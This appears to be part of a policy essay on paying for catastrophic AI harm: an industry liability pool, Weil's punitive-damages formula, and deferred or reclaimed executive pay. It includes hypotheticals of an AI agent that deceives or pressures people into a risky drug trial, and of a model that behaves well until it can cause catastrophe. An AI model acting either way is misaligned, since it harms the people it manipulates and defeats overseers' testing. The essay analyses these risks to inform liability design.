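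The pool does not directly make the liable developer more careful. Friedman thinks the cleanest way to limit recklessness is to make rivals pay nothing until the developer has paid all it can. The developer in the earlier example would then still have $200 billion to lose and want to spend $0.69 billion on safety, so any improvement would have to come from its rivals.

Rivals would have a strong reason to step in. If the developer spent another $1.6 billion on safety and cut its risk from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, its rivals' expected bill would fall by $3.2 billion. The developer would save only $800 million, so someone would have to pay it the other $800 million or threaten it. A rival that owed a fifth of the rivals' bill would save $640 million, too little to justify paying the $800 million alone, but two such rivals would gain by paying it together.

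Friedman expects developers to make agreements of this kind. They might set common safety practices, pay for outside audits or share tools for controlling dangerous models. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer more coverage to members that meet stricter standards. Because agreements between competitors could break antitrust law, Friedman suggests that Congress explicitly exempt these.

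AI developers would find it harder to inspect each other than nuclear utilities did. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies, so they had little to fear from showing each other how they worked. A frontier developer's secrets would be worth billions to the rivals inspecting it, and those rivals would profit from delaying its next model on safety grounds. An independent inspector could reduce both problems.

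If rivals start paying only once the developer is bankrupt, the developer keeps its incentive to be careful. But Friedman worries that bankruptcy could destroy the company best able to prevent further harm, or send its staff and models to a less scrupulous owner, and thinks it might be better to keep such a company in business. The law could instead make rivals start paying when losses exceed a fixed sum or a set percentage of the developer's capacity, or when an official decides. In the example, if rivals took over after the first $100 billion, the developer would have only $100 billion at stake and would spend nothing on safety. Friedman would limit the damage to its incentives by treating the rivals' money as a loan and cutting the developer off from government grants.

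Friedman also has a good answer to the objection that any pool encourages recklessness. The public already pays for the harm that developers can't cover, and it has little say over how they behave. A pool would move that cost to rival developers, who understand the danger and can complain about it.

Each company's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this risk from the company's computing power, parameter counts and AI revenue, much as the US agency that insures bank deposits charges banks by formula. But these figures measure a developer's size, so a company that halved its risk through better testing would owe the same share as before unless the formula also included safety audit results.

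Membership in the pool is another weak point. If a startup with $5 billion causes a $1 trillion disaster, its rivals in the pool pay more than 99 percent of the damages. Large developers would therefore have a strong incentive to inspect small ones, but also to lobby for rules that put them out of business. American courts might collect nothing from a foreign developer with no assets in the United States. The pool also pays only when a court holds someone liable, so it would work best alongside a strict liability law like the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

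### Charging for a catastrophe through a smaller accident

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which repay what the victim lost. Punitive damages are an additional award. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens.

Weil gives the example of an AI agent that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the agent was safe, and couldn't have known that it would fail in such a limited way. Weil would therefore charge the developer for the worse outcomes it had risked as well as for the illnesses.

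Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is 0.01 percent of $10 trillion, or $1 billion. If the developer is to expect to pay that $1 billion through an accident that happens only 1 percent of the time, the award must be

$1 billion / 1% = $100 billion

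This is a hundred times the harm that the accident did. It would take half of Anthropic's cash and might bankrupt OpenAI.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one victim's punitive award:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect damages, here $1 billion. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total harm the developer should have expected for which damages could be collected. If one victim suffers the whole accident, C_P is $1 billion and C_T is 1 percent of that, or $10 million, so the award is $100 billion. Weil also describes C_T as the harm the model has actually done. Under that definition, the award would fall to $1 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $10 million for a risk that costs the public $1 billion.

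The last term compares how closely different accidents are related to the catastrophe. E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10 percent. E_A is the average across all the accidents. Suppose the model could cause two kinds of $1 billion accident, each with a 1 percent chance. E_P is 1 for deception by an agent and 0.2 for an ordinary software fault. The award would be about $83 billion for the deception and $17 billion for the software fault. The developer would still expect to pay $1 billion in total, but it would have more reason to prevent the deception.

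Critics doubt that a jury could estimate a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe when experts disagree enormously. Weil answers that the jury would hear expert witnesses and safety test results, and would only have to decide what a reasonable developer should have believed at release. Juries need not be accurate as long as they don't systematically overestimate or underestimate the risk. Weil adds that regulators would need to know even more, because they would have to decide both how large the risk is and what developers should do about it.

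The reply about mistakes works only if the developer can pay every award. Suppose nine juries in ten would award $10 billion and the tenth would award $910 billion. The average is the correct $100 billion. But a developer with $200 billion could pay only that much of the largest award, so it would pay $29 billion on average. Uncertainty about the risk would therefore make punitive damages too weak even if juries were right on average.

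Developers might also respond by reducing only the risk of small accidents, which Weil calls "a failure mode I'm worried about" and designed the formula to prevent. If a developer halves the chance of the $1 billion accident but leaves the catastrophic risk alone, the award doubles to $200 billion and the developer's expected payment stays the same. The developer saves money only by reducing the catastrophic risk or eliminating the small accidents completely.

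The answer again depends on the developer's wealth. If the developer cuts the chance of the small accident to 0.1 percent, the formula gives an award of $1 trillion, but the developer can lose only $200 billion. Its expected payment falls from $1 billion to $200 million and it appears much safer, although the danger of catastrophe to the public has not changed.

The remedy therefore depends on how likely warning accidents are relative to the catastrophe. In the example they are 100 times as likely, so a developer with $200 billion could pay the full charge for a catastrophe of up to $20 trillion. If they were only 10 times as likely, the limit would be $2 trillion. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the remedy fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. A catastrophe caused by a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would be one example.

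American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil doubts that courts will drop the recklessness requirement, but thinks that state legislatures could and that a clear statute might ease the constitutional problem by giving developers fair warning. Even so, that warning might not be enough to uphold an award of 100 times the compensatory damages.

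A government could charge developers before any harm occurs, for example by taxing large training runs, but Weil objects that nobody can yet measure a model's risk well enough to set the charge.

### Holding back managers' pay

A company can delay part of its managers' pay for several years and cancel it if their decisions turn out badly. It can also reclaim pay they have already received. Unlike most shareholders, these managers decide how long to test a model and when to release it.

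Banks offer the most experience with making executives share in losses. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns together took about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. They kept that money when both banks collapsed in 2008. After the crisis, European rules made banks delay at least 40 percent of many senior employees' bonuses, and from 2015 British banks had to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years.

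The form of the delayed pay seems to matter. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks did no better in the crisis, and possibly worse, when their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with those of shareholders. But Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found that banks were less likely to fail when their chief executives held more of their wealth in pensions and other deferred pay owed by the bank. Such an executive is partly a lender to the bank and gains little from a gamble. Both studies show only correlations, and cautious people may prefer cautious banks and secure pensions. The earlier study of New England bankers is better evidence that a personal stake changes behavior, though those bankers could lose their own property as well as their pay.

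Boards can reclaim pay in practice. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board canceled or took back more than $130 million of two executives' pay in 2016 and 2017. The misconduct had gone on for years, so the possibility of losing pay had not stopped it.

Delayed pay in an AI developer's own shares would help with accidents that the company survives, because the board could cancel shares that still had value. Cancelling them would add no penalty after a disaster that had already made them worthless. For those disasters, the company would need to put cash or other investments in a trust that pays out only if no disaster occurs.

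The threat of losing money would change a manager's mind about a rare disaster only if the sums were very large. In the earlier choice between two release plans, the faster one raised the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 5 percent. Suppose it also earned the chief executive an extra $50 million, which a disaster would cancel. The executive would prefer the slower plan only if a disaster would also wipe out nearly $1 billion of their other money. The threat of losing pay deters frequent failures much more strongly.

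It also does little for victims. If each of Anthropic's seven founders had $1 billion in such a trust and all of it went to victims, the victims could collect 3.5 percent more than from the company's $200 billion alone. A manager who has already received the money may have spent it or left the company long before anyone discovers the harm.

### What each remedy does at three sizes of loss

The table assumes a developer with $200 billion, except where it mentions smaller ones.

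| Remedy | $20 billion accident | $1 trillion disaster | A loss that nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets and insurance | makes small developers pay or leave | $20 billion of insurance covers 2 percent | pays nothing; insurers' inspections might help |
| Industry pool | pays for small developers' accidents | might pay in full, at ruinous cost to rivals | pays nothing; rivals' pressure might help |
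| Punitive damages | little need, since ordinary damages cover it | full charge if warning accidents are at least 5 times as likely | full charge only if they are about 550,000 times as likely |
| Delayed or reclaimed pay | a useful extra deterrent | pays almost nothing; weak deterrent | no added deterrent |

For a $20 billion accident, a minimum requirement is the simplest remedy, because the largest developers can already pay and only smaller ones can't. For a $1 trillion disaster, only the pool could raise most of the money. Punitive damages could do more to change the developer's choices, but only if smaller accidents gave enough warning.

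The figure of 550,000 comes from valuing 8 billion lives at $13.7 million each, which gives about $110 quadrillion. At that value, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $110 billion. The developer could pay the full charge only if a warning accident was more likely than not. Placing a higher value on future generations would make the full charge impossible to pay. Weil suggests that if warning accidents turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to require approval before models are released, as they do with new drugs.
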